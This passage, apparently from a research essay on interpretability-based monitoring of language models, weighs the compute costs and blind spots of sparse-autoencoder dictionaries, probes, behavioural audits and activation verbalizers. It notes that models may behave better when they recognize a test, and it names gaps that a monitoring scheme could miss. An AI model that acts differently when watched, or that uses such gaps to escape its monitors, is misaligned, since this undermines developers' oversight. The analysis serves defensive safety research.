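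A dictionary can be used to detect a change in a feature without examples of misbehaviour. For instance, it can reveal that a feature promoting the words "loyal" and "faithful" has become more active, even if nobody was looking for those words. Dictionaries can therefore produce unexpected observations, but this doesn't show that they catch dangerous changes that probes miss. Nghiem and colleagues didn't test their SAE on the reduced calibration data, and an SAE monitor that relies on calibrated scores could fail there too.

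Behavioural tests have the advantage of measuring what the developer ultimately cares about, and short ones take very little compute. Asking Kimi K2 the 72 questions that Nghiem and colleagues used, with 300-token answers, would take as much compute as training on about 8,000 tokens, plus 72 calls to a grading model. Thorough tests take much more. Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Opus 4.5 covered about 1,800 investigations. If each produced 30,000 tokens, the audited model would process 54 million tokens, which takes about 1.7 times as much compute as one update of the middle-layer dictionary, before counting the models that ask the questions and grade the answers (own calculations). A dictionary update can therefore take less compute than a thorough behavioural audit. It can also provide evidence that behavioural tests can't, because a model may behave better when it recognizes a test.

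The activation verbalizer is a stronger alternative, because it too can reveal concepts that nobody listed beforehand, and in the Mythos Preview episode it revealed more. But if the verbalizer is as large as Kimi K2 and writes 50 tokens about each activation, describing one activation takes nearly 2,000 times as much compute as encoding it with the middle-layer SAE (own calculation). Applying it to every token at every checkpoint would take far too much compute. A developer could use the SAE to scan everything and the verbalizer to explain what the SAE flags, but this would miss activations like the ones about grading unless something else had flagged them. Verbalizing a small random sample of the remaining tokens could reveal concepts that the dictionary lacks.
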